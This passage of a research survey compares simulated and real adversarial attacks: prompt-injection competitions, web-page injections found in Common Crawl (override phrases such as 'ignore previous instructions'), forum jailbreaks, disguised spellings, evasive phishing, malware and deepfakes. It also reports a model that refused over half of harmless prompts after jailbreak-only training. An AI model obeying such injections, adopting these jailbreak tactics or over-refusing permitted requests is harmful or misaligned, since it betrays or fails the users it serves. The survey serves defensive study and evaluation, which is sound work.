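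The hours in this example are invented, and the order of submission is only a rough sign of effort, since the last team may have started late. Still, the result shows that ranking attacks by queries can produce a different order from ranking them by speed. The result may also reflect the competition's rules, which rewarded teams for saving queries and so gave them a reason to work slowly. A phisher who wants a page online quickly might prefer the third team's approach.

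Organisers can also record how long attackers work. In the study by Li and colleagues, successful jailbreaks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The 30-minute limit kept these averages low, because any attempt that took longer counted as a failure.

### Playing for points

Critics of these exercises can object that entrants are not real attackers. They play for points or prizes, don't risk arrest, and do whatever the scoring rule rewards. HackAPrompt, for example, rewarded entrants for making a model output a specified phrase, which is of no use to a criminal.

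Organisers can reply that they choose the goal and can make it match a criminal's. The later competitions did this by having entrants try to steal records and send unauthorised messages. Dziemian and colleagues added concealment to the goal because a real attacker usually benefits if the victim notices nothing. But a more realistic goal can be harder to score. In most scenarios, a language model rated the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the attack had to score above 7 on all of them. An attack could therefore succeed with a high enough rating from the model even if a human user would have noticed something.

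Even with a realistic goal, entrants can know more than a real attacker would. In the successor competition, they could read the whole conversation up to the attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which a criminal would have to find out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is more permissive than real conditions, and call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

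This is true of the entrants' knowledge but not of their effort. The number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended, so more time would probably have produced more. The prize money totaled $40,000, while the criminals who fooled the Chinese tax office obtained $77 million. Li and colleagues point out that a real attacker can spend all their time on a few harmful requests, whereas the red-teamers in the study had to work through 240.

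The lack of risk to entrants probably makes systems look weaker than they are. An entrant can fail 506 times and try again, but a real service might close the account long before that. Pfister and colleagues used the Gandalf data to estimate the effect of ending a session after three blocked prompts. With the combined defence, this would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the individual defences caught. The estimate holds only if players would have behaved the same way under the stricter rule. Players who knew about the limit might have been more careful, and a criminal might open another account.

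Organisers could add such a limit to a competition, or take points away for each failure. They could also replace the simulated tools with real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a new three-week competition, with large prizes, in which people attack agent software that is already in commercial use. The report calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind, but Reflection is one of its sponsors, and the entrants still have permission to attack.

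Even a perfectly realistic exercise can't show what criminals want, because the organisers choose the goals. Feffer and colleagues write, "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery." If nobody asks entrants to manipulate insulin prices, the log will contain no attempts to do so, however many criminals are trying it. The share of attempts aimed at each goal also depends on the organisers' list of goals and the prizes they offer. A company can use such a log to find out whether a determined person could make its agent leak a patient's records, but not to estimate how many people will try.

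## Whether attacks found in the world resemble simulated ones

To learn what attackers want, researchers have to study attacks that people made for their own reasons. Several groups have collected such attacks from web pages, forums, comment sections, phishing sites and malware archives, and some have compared them with laboratory attacks. The collected attacks are mostly cruder than laboratory ones, but how much this matters varies by field. Each collection also leaves out attackers its method could not find.

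### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most detailed evidence on prompt injection comes from Khodayari and colleagues. Their largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan the internet for connected machines and can find servers that no web page links to.

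The researchers searched a billion pages for phrases from known injections, because running a language model over them all would have cost too much. They gathered the injections from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then created variants by swapping words, such as "commands" for "instructions". The resulting 3,963 phrases produced 31,206 matches.

Some matches were harmless, since a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same words as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches that shared a phrase, surrounding text and position on the page. They labelled each common group as a whole and read the remaining cases one by one. They confirmed a match if the text was an instruction to an AI system rather than a quotation or explanation of one.

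| Source | Matches | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 99% |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49% |

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed more than half of the injections without judging their context. These 7,887 of the 15,387 injections were in response headers, the few lines of technical information a web server sends before a page. The researchers accepted every match in a header because such phrases have no ordinary use there. The rule is sensible, but it can't distinguish a serious instruction from a joke.

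The injections appeared on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about one page in 124,000. Khodayari and colleagues call this a lower bound and note that Google's 2026 scan of the same archive gave no estimate of how common injections are. Their three sources contained 2,140 affected hosts when counted separately and 2,042 after duplicates were removed, so at most 98 hosts appeared in more than one source. This suggests that searching a single source can miss many affected hosts.

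### Few wordings and few sites

Many of the injections differ only in a word or two, such as the topic of a story that the AI system should tell. Khodayari and colleagues grouped texts whose main words largely overlapped into 363 templates. Of these, 54 account for 95% of the injections, and 144 appear only once.

Some of this repetition comes from a handful of websites. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, five occur on only one or two hosts. Another of the ten, an instruction to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, and a header named X-LLM contains injections on 1,017 hosts. These nearly equal counts suggest that a single operator or program is responsible for about half of all the hosts in the collection. A test set with the same proportions would mostly measure how models respond to injections from a few site owners.

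About 99% of the injections try to override the model's task, usually by telling it to ignore earlier instructions, and 43% also use language typical of jailbreaks. Only about 2% ask the model to play a role. Entrants in the 2025 agent competition used more elaborate methods, such as text that imitated the model's own reasoning. But the 99% figure is partly due to the search terms, which included phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The search would probably have missed an injection that only stated a false price or politely asked for a link.

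Real and simulated injections are more alike in how they are hidden. About 70% of real injections on the web are in parts of a page that browsers don't show, such as headers, code comments and descriptions meant for search engines. Others use tiny type or text in the same colour as the background. In total, about 87% are invisible to a human visitor.

### What the site owners wanted

In LLMail-Inject, an outsider sends an email to trick someone else's assistant. Injections on the web usually come from the site's own operators, who placed 80.6% of those in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers who post job advertisements, and 1.8% came from users' comments.

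The goals also differ from those in the competitions. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose, allowing more than one label for each:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the output or disrupt the system | 8,894 | Print "cabbage" five million times |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not use this page for training |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Begin the job application with "I AM A BOT" |
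| Override the task for an unclear reason | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Give this job candidate a perfect score |
| Extract secrets | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Many operators apparently wanted to keep out scrapers, programs that copy a site's content automatically. Khodayari and colleagues classify both protecting data and exposing AI visitors as defensive. These texts are still attack instances as defined earlier, because their authors want the model to abandon the task its user gave it. But many users would lose only a summary, whereas the competition entrants tried to steal records or send unauthorised messages.

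Only about one injection in 1,200 tried to extract secrets, so a benchmark made up mainly of data theft doesn't represent what an AI system encounters on an average web page. Tests of data theft are still useful, because one stolen customer database can do more damage than thousands of spoiled summaries.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They removed duplicate prompts, picked 100 at random with one page for each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the raw server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. This made 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model followed the injection and whether it pointed it out.

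| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed it out | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The small models have up to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, are available only through their developers, who don't publish the models' sizes. The closed models' 0.6% represents five runs, too few to rank them against the medium models.

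The format also affected how often models followed the injections. They followed 3.9% in plain text, 1.1% in HTML and in snapshots, and 0.2% in raw responses. Small models followed 8% in plain text. Khodayari and colleagues explain that plain text removes the signs that someone has hidden a passage, so the injection looks like part of the article.

Some of the low rates have causes other than robustness. HTML and raw responses were often too long for the models, which produced no usable answer in 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw-response runs. Excluding errors raises the overall rate among small models from 4.2% to 5.0%. Some runs may also have contained no injection, because injections in a header appear only in the raw response, not in the other three formats, and conversion to plain text normally removes those in code comments.

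Success rates in the later agent competition fell in a similar range, from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model, but the two tests measured different things. Competition entrants could watch the agent respond and try again, while the people who wrote the web pages were writing for unknown visitors, and each prompt got one try per model and format. A success in the competition also required a concealed harmful action, whereas in the summarising test the model only had to follow an injected instruction to change its language or writing style.

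The summarising task also made some injections impossible to obey. One prompt in the collection asks an AI visitor to request a certain page and include its model's name in the request. A browsing agent could do that, but a model that can only write a summary cannot. An instruction meant for programs that fill in job applications would also have little effect on a summary.

Agents could therefore be more vulnerable than these figures suggest, or less vulnerable if their developers have added safeguards. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to put real and simulated injections into the same pages, give the same agents the same tasks and judge success by the same rule.

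### Jailbreaks that people share

Someone who writes a jailbreak sees the model's answer within seconds and can revise the prompt, while someone who plants a web injection may never learn whether it worked. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

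The researchers relied mainly on users' own labels to identify jailbreak prompts. A prompt counted, for instance, if its poster had tagged it as a jailbreak or if it came from a forum devoted to them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a published agreement score of 0.925 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That score doesn't measure how often they agreed with the posters' tags.

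The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. Many combined several methods, such as inventing a fictional setting and claiming special privileges. They look very different from the jailbreaks Ben-Tov and colleagues studied, in which an algorithm adds a suffix to a harmful request.

People developed these jailbreaks in a way that is closer to an adaptive attack. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days and worked on an average of nine prompts each.

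The five most effective of these 1,405 jailbreak prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The average prompt did worse. By November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time against a new version of ChatGPT. But Shen and colleagues raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks from 48% to 86% by changing 10% of the words. An attacker who had seen the old prompts fail could easily have made such changes.

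These success rates also depend on questions that the people who posted the prompts did not ask. Shen and colleagues combined the collected prompts with their own questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted. Across the six models they tested, the attacks succeeded most often on political lobbying (85.5%), followed by legal opinions (79.4%). Neither rate measures help with the most serious crimes. Although the prompts are real, the test doesn't show what the people who used them wanted from the model.

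### Spellings that people use

Le and colleagues tested whether people use the altered spellings that attack algorithms produce to disguise abusive words. They had three algorithms generate all their versions of certain offensive words, then searched for these versions in real comments. TextBugger imitates typing errors, VIPER adds accents to letters, and DeepWordBug replaces letters with similar-looking characters. Le and colleagues ran the same test on Anthro, their own method, which takes its spellings from text that people have written.

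| Method | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| Anthro | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The two columns come from different tests. The Reddit test covered only five common offensive words and counted a spelling if at least 50 people had used it. VIPER and DeepWordBug each produced just 31 spellings for this test. The news test covered more than 3,000 words and 34 million comments. Anthro's lead is expected because its spellings come from real text, but the low shares for the other methods show that people rarely or never write most of the spellings those methods produce.

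People play with sound and meaning in ways that fixed rules miss. They write "diiirty" or "de-pres-sion", or turn "democrats" into "democRATs" as an insult. An algorithm that swaps neighbouring letters turns "garbage" into "gabrage", which is harder to recognise. Le and colleagues showed readers pairs of altered comments that had both fooled a classifier. The readers more often chose Anthro's version as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person.

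A spelling that people rarely use can still expose a weakness. VIPER's spellings hardly occur in real comments, but they fooled the RoBERTa classifiers in almost every attempt. They mostly failed against BERT, which removes accents before processing the text. A company that looked only at its users' current spellings would have had no reason to test accented ones, though a troll could start using them at any time.

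An attack can also become less realistic or harder to read when researchers move a spelling found on the internet into another sentence. Ye and colleagues made 2,120 sentences this way and asked paid workers to judge them. They discarded 413 because workers failed to identify the altered word, and kept 1,339 of the other 1,707 after workers rated their quality. Workers rejected more than 30% of the sentences with missing letters or special characters.

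Two other steps made the set less like everyday abuse. Ye and colleagues chose rare kinds of disguise more often than random selection would have, to make the set more varied. Before inserting any disguises, they had also dropped comments with non-standard English words, which would have removed many comments whose writers had disguised a word themselves.

It is often unclear whether a real misspelling is an attack. The writer may have wanted to be funny, sharpen an insult or save time. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of human-written alterations, does not require that an altered text fool a model. Under its definition, "democRATs" belongs in the database even if the writer was not trying to evade an abuse filter.

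### Phishing pages that also have to fool people

A phishing page has to get past a detector and then convince a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pages convince people, using 470 participants in the United States. All of them saw legitimate pages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half also saw real evasive pages and phishing pages that the researchers had altered to fool their own detector. The real evasive pages were 28 of the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had found in a commercial detector's records.

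| Type of phishing page | Share of answers that recognised it |
|---|---|
| Altered by researchers: new background | 50% |
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered by researchers: small images at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered by researchers: password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Real evasive | 63% |
| Altered by researchers: added typing errors | 85% |

On this measure, three of the four laboratory attacks were more convincing than the real ones. Each of the three differed from ordinary phishing pages by an amount that could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain how the real evasive pages and the pages with typing errors differed from ordinary phishing pages.

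Differences between the detectors may explain part of the pattern. The researchers' detector examined features of a page's code, so they could fool it with changes that meant little to a human visitor. The commercial detector classified pages by their appearance, so phishers had to alter things that people see, such as logos. Even so, of the 594 comments on the real pages that Yuan and colleagues analysed, 131 gave the text as a reason for suspicion and only 56 mentioned the logo.

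The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants who saw the real pages also saw one with obvious typing errors, which may have made them more suspicious of the rest. The real pages imitated eight brands, compared with 15 for the other types. All participants knew the study was about phishing, so people simply trying to log in would probably recognise fewer fakes.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, avoided this last problem by advertising their study as a survey about website content. They showed 126 people screenshots of 18 real phishing pages that had got past part of a commercial detector, and of two legitimate pages. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page. The average rating for the phishing pages was about 4, and the first five pages averaged about 4.5.

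These ratings may overstate how many people would have entered a password, since a participant could agree with the statement just because the page had a PayPal logo. The researchers also hand-picked the 18 pages from hundreds that the security company had supplied, most of them poorly made. They chose a mixture of good and bad fakes and showed the most convincing ones first. Together, the two studies suggest that real evasive pages vary greatly in quality, so an average for "real attacks" depends heavily on which pages the researchers choose.

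### Who is missing from collected attacks

Like Apruzzese and colleagues, Draganovic and colleagues took their pages from those a detector was uncertain about, so their sample left out pages that had fooled it completely.

The effect on a measured failure rate can be large. Let $L$ be 1 if a detector fails on an attack and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s$ be the probability that the attack ends up in a collection. The average failure rate over all real attacks is $R_{\text{obs}}$, as before. In a large collection, the rate will be about

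$$R_{\text{coll}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_A[sL]}{\mathbb{E}_A[s]}=R_{\text{obs}}+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,L)}{\mathbb{E}_A[s]}$$

The collection gives the right failure rate only when the covariance between whether an attack succeeds and whether it enters the collection is zero. The covariance is negative if successful attacks are less likely than unsuccessful ones to enter the collection, and positive if they are more likely to.

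Suppose phishers send 1,000 pages to a detector, which catches 800 and misses 200. The company records all 800, and victims report 20 of those it missed. The collection contains 820 pages, 20 of which were missed, so the detector's failure rate appears to be 2.4% when it is actually 20%. Collecting more pages in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

Selection can also make a sample of real attacks harder to detect than usual. *EMBER2024* (2025) presents 3,238,315 files for testing malware detectors, with a separate challenge set of malicious files that no antivirus product detected at first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that this set has 6,315 files. The detector released with the dataset caught 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, but it did much worse on the challenge set.

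Every antivirus product in the original check scores 0% on the challenge set, just as each target model does on TCAB's attacks against it. The set can show whether a new detector catches malware that existing products miss, but the result can't be used to estimate how well the detector handles malware in general. The set also omits malicious files that everyone still considers harmless, because a file is labelled malicious only once someone has recognised it as such. Some of the 6,315 files may have escaped detection only because they were new, without their authors trying to fool a classifier.

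A phrase search has a different limitation. Khodayari and colleagues could find only wordings close to those others had already described, and they warn that they may have missed injections in other languages, in images or in disguised text. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler a page without it. The archive also covers pages behind a login poorly, although agents that handle customer accounts may work there.

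A single crawl is more likely to catch attacks that stay up for a long time. A crawler that visits once on a random day of the year has about a 1 in 365 chance of seeing a malicious page that is up for only one day. Khodayari and colleagues found copies from a year earlier for 89% of the Common Crawl pages that contained injections, and about two thirds of these copies already contained an injection.

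Jailbreak prompts collected from forums come disproportionately from people who want an audience. Shen and colleagues, for example, searched a public directory for Discord servers and examined the 20 largest that matched. Someone who uses a jailbreak for fraud has reason not to post it publicly, since the developer might read it and change the model. Researchers may therefore learn more about hobbyists than about criminals from these prompts.

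Even when an attack enters a collection, its target and purpose may remain unknown. A few web injections use headers named after ChatGPT or OpenAI, but most address any AI system that reads them. For 2,632 injections, about one in six of the total, Khodayari and colleagues could tell that the author wanted to override the model's task but not why. Researchers can count how often such an injection changes a summary, but they can't tell from that whether it did what its author intended.

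## Whether defences built on simulated attacks hold against real ones

A company that can't collect enough real attacks may train its model on simulated ones and hope that it also learns to stop real ones. Models often do worse on real attacks than on those in their training data, for several possible reasons. Attackers may use methods that were missing from the training data. The ordinary inputs may also differ, as when a model trained on studio recordings receives phone videos. Or the training data may be out of date because a bank has changed its logo or a better image generator has appeared. The remedy depends on the cause, so the most informative studies vary one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

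### Cheap attacks and feasible ones

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on attacks generated without the practical limits on an attacker, then changed only the attack, testing the models on attacks that stay within those limits. In network traffic, for example, the total bytes sent must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection, but a gradient attack that changes each value separately does not preserve this equality.

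Such attacks are fast, which gives developers a good reason to use them anyway. In the malware task, projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds per example. A method that edits the actual file and runs it to check that it still works took 45 seconds, about 22,650 times as long.

The text task used reviews, tweets and news articles. The low-compute attack was DeepWordBug, which changes characters ("pKorly executed comedy"), and the feasible one was TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms ("faintly executed comedy"). The researchers then attacked all the models with PWWS, another synonym method, which had not been used to train any of the models.

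In another task, the models had to recognise traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The attack that needed little computation was projected gradient descent, and none of its examples obeyed the known constraints on traffic. The feasible attack was FENCE, which also follows gradients but adjusts related values together. For Windows malware, the feasible attack was AIMED, which makes random edits to a malicious file, tests the results on an isolated machine and develops the most promising versions further.

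| Task | Accuracy under feasible attack, no attack training | After training on cheap attacks | After training on feasible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Offensive tweets | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| News articles | 32% | 40% | 46% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 71% | 100% | 100% |
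| Windows malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

In the text task, training on quickly generated attacks gave between about a third and just over half of the improvement that training on feasible ones gave. For botnets, the quickly generated attacks worked just as well as the feasible ones and reduced performance on unaltered traffic less. For malware, they were almost useless. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the malware detector on examples from a search that obeyed the known constraints on malware data. This search took 36 seconds per example, not much less than AIMED, and it didn't help either. Examples that obey those constraints may still not match any working file.

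Training on more examples from low-compute attacks made no difference. The malware detector was no more robust with four times as many, and the text models never became as robust as those trained on TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues advise developers to try low-compute attacks on a small scale first and to abandon them if they bring no improvement.

### Why protection carried over for botnets

To explain these results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where each attack moved its examples. For text, they used the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes for a sentence. For botnets and malware, they used the measurements that the model receives as input.

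They calculated the cosine similarity between the cheap and the feasible attack on the same example, which is 1 if both move it in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. They also measured how far each attack went, as a ratio they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is distance, $x$ is the original example and $\hat{x}$ the altered one. The point $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example of the class the attacker wants to imitate, provided the model classifies it correctly. For malware, that is the nearest harmless file.

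On botnet traffic, the average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the dataset. In the dataset that the researchers examined more closely, both attacks relied mainly on the same measurement, the bytes sent from one network port. On malware, the similarity was only 0.39. The gradient attack moved its examples 0.02 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, while AIMED moved its examples 42 times that distance. Training on the gradient attack's examples exposed the detector to tiny changes close to the original files, far from the files AIMED produced.

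Direction and distance alone can't explain the results. For the text models, the two attacks had a directional similarity of about 0.9 and moved examples about equally far, yet protection was only partial. On the Neris botnet data, the similarity was no higher and FENCE moved examples four times as far as the gradient attack, yet protection was complete. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews, so DeepWordBug's examples missed much of the area they covered.

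The containment condition from the case for simulation offers a simpler explanation of the two extremes. In the botnet task, both attacks had the same limit on total change, so the gradient attack could make any change FENCE could. In the malware task, AIMED made changes far beyond the low-compute attack's limit.

All of these attacks, including the feasible ones, are simulated. AIMED produces malware that runs, but no criminal made it. A text attack counted as realistic if the altered sentence kept its grammar and meaning and didn't look suspicious. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. However, Le and colleagues found that people who want to disguise abuse misspell words on purpose, so a filter for offensive tweets may need training on odd spellings more than on synonyms. The study shows how protection transfers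 between two kinds of simulated attack, but not how much training on either kind protects against attacks by people.

### Phishing detectors outside the laboratory

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors that judge a page by its appearance, using pages that criminals had put online. One detector, Phishpedia, has a list of brands with their logos and web addresses. It locates the logo on a screenshot, finds the closest match on the list, and raises an alarm if the page's address doesn't belong to that brand.

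The test set contained 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, imitating 270 brands. All seven detectors did worse than their designers had reported on curated data. Ji and colleagues put the loss at 20.7% but don't show how they calculated it. One detector, PhishZoo, caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 94% of legitimate ones.

Much of Phishpedia's shortfall had little to do with evasion. With its original list, it caught 74% of the pages that imitated brands on the list. After Ji and colleagues added newer logos and other variants, it caught 88%. On all 270 brands it caught 70%, which works out at 31% for the brands missing from the list. A phisher who imitates a small bank may just be targeting that bank's customers, without knowing that its logo is missing from the detector's list.

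To find out what phishers did do, the researchers looked at 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. They describe three ways past the detectors:

- exploiting a step in the detector's procedure, for example by showing a QR code to a detector that expects a login form
- using a logo that looks right but scores just under the detector's threshold for a match
- making a simple visible change, such as removing the logo or changing its colour

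Ji and colleagues suggest that the near misses could be a sign of deliberate adversarial manipulation. The evidence is weak because they looked only at pages the detectors had missed. For Phishpedia, 190 of the 206 closest imitations scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83, but a careless copy of a logo could also easily score in that range. Of all 1,000 pages Phishpedia missed, 19% had a logo version that wasn't on its list, which may only mean that the list was out of date.

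Counting tactics among missed pages doesn't show how much each one contributes to a miss, since a page can differ from the real site in many ways. Ji and colleagues therefore tested the tactics under controlled conditions. They took genuine pages from 110 brands, changed only the logo or its surroundings, and paired the pages with false addresses such as "faceb00k.com". They also added nearly invisible changes computed by five attack algorithms.

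| Change | Share of pages Phishpedia caught |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Logo rotated slightly | 66% |
| Nearly invisible changes by algorithms | 59% |
| Page blurred | 32% |
| Logo recoloured | 18% |
| Logo removed | 11% |

Even when the logo was unchanged, Phishpedia missed a third of the pages, partly because it ignores the ending of an address and so accepts "capitalone.aaa" as Capital One. Recolouring the logo reduced detection far more than the algorithms' changes did. But the algorithms computed those changes for one model, and Ji and colleagues transferred them to the others. An attack made for Phishpedia itself might have worked better.

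Because everything else on the page stayed the same, the differences in the table come from the attack alone. The test doesn't show whether victims would trust a page with a recoloured logo, since the researchers checked 500 of the images themselves instead of running a user study. They recommend training detectors on altered logos but didn't test whether this would help against new phishing pages.

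### Deepfakes that circulated online

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that never happened. Its maker usually wants to fool people and may give no thought to detectors. Deepfakes from the internet are therefore a good test of how well detectors work on what people post, but a poor test of how well they resist deliberate evasion.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Most came from social media, and many reached the researchers through TrueMedia.org, a free service that journalists and fact-checkers used to check suspicious material. The researchers labelled each item as real or fake by tracing its source and looking for signs of AI use. They then compared how published detectors performed on this collection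 and on the data their designers had used.

Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\bigl(s(x_{\text{fake}})>s(x_{\text{real}})\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. For each medium, the table shows the published detector that did best after *fine-tuning*, or further training, on part of the new collection.

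| Medium and detector | Designers' test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video (GenConViT) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio (P3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images (NPR) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

On average, the AUC fell by 48% for audio and 45% for images. Chandra and colleagues report a 50% fall for video, but the scores they publish for the three video detectors imply 41%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so falls of this size leave a detector barely better than guessing.

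The researchers fine-tuned the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. Fine-tuning recovered about four fifths of the lost performance for P3, somewhat more than half for GenConViT and less than half for NPR. The researchers think there were too few images to train on. After fine-tuning, one image detector labelled every image fake. Both parts of the collection date from the same year, so the recovery may not last once people start using other generators.

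None of the 22 commercial detectors reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues chose that threshold because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items, and they take it as a lower estimate of what a human analyst can do. The comparison favours people, because they could look up where a clip came from, while the detectors had only the file. It also favours commercial audio detectors, because when the labellers couldn't tell from sources whether a recording was fake, they called it fake only if at least two of those detectors agreed.

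An analysis of the errors suggests possible causes. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. Fine-tuning reduced this gap to 5.4%, which suggests that the detectors' training data was out of date. Fine-tuned audio detectors were 17.94% less accurate on clips with background music and 7.21% less accurate on languages other than English. Genuine clips also contain music and other languages, so these errors can't all come from a change in how people make fakes.

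Both the fakes and the genuine items in the collection were probably also harder to classify than average, because people often sent in items when they couldn't tell whether they were real. A detector that scores 0.63 on this collection might do better on everything that people upload in a day.

Later studies also found material like this hard to judge. *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2025) found the audio part of this collection the most difficult of its test sets, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detector, cites audits of commercial tools that found a similar gap. *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) used nine publicly available commercial services to make fakes, an approach between simulation and observation. Existing detectors had trouble with these too, so they can fail on fakes from current tools even when researchers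 choose what the fakes show.

### Training on tactics from real conversations

Fine-tuning on real examples helped, but Chandra and colleagues found them too expensive to collect and label for large-scale training. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a way to generate more attacks from a small number of real ones. The method extracts tactics from real conversations and has a language model combine them into new jailbreaks.

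The researchers started with two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They kept 16,854 prompts that came from conversations a moderation tool had flagged and that also drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers sorted into 5,688 groups. For example, some users put a content warning before the harmful text or presented the harm as a joke.

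A language model makes each new jailbreak by rewriting a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics. Two filters remove results that have drifted off topic or become harmless. Nobody outside the laboratory wrote the finished prompts, so they are simulated attacks made from observed parts, like the sentences of Ye and colleagues.

The method's main advantage is the variety of jailbreaks it finds. Against GPT-4, it found a working jailbreak for 79.9% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its own attack. The researchers also measured how often each method could find a target number of different jailbreaks for a request within 30 tries, averaged over targets from one to five. On that measure, the new method scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%.

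They used the method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. It contains 82,728 jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts written in the same convoluted style. The rest are plain requests, half harmful and half harmless but similar in form. To test the set, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. They then tested the resulting models on new jailbreaks from their own method and human-written ones from *Do Anything Now*, the study by Shen and colleagues.

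| Safety data in training | Own jailbreaks that worked | Human-written jailbreaks that worked | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Earlier public safety data | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| Only jailbreaks from WildJailbreak | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Those jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the same style | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All of WildJailbreak's four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

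The model trained only on jailbreaks resisted 99% of new ones from the same method, but human-written ones succeeded 44% of the time. It also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in the same style. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like the method's output, harmful or not. When the training data also included harmless prompts in that style, human-written jailbreaks succeeded 16% of the time. Training on ordinary inputs can therefore improve protection against attacks as well as prevent false alarms.

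The full training set gave better protection than the earlier public data, even though the public data included prompts from *Do Anything Now*. The model's general abilities hardly declined. One standard score was slightly lower and another was higher.

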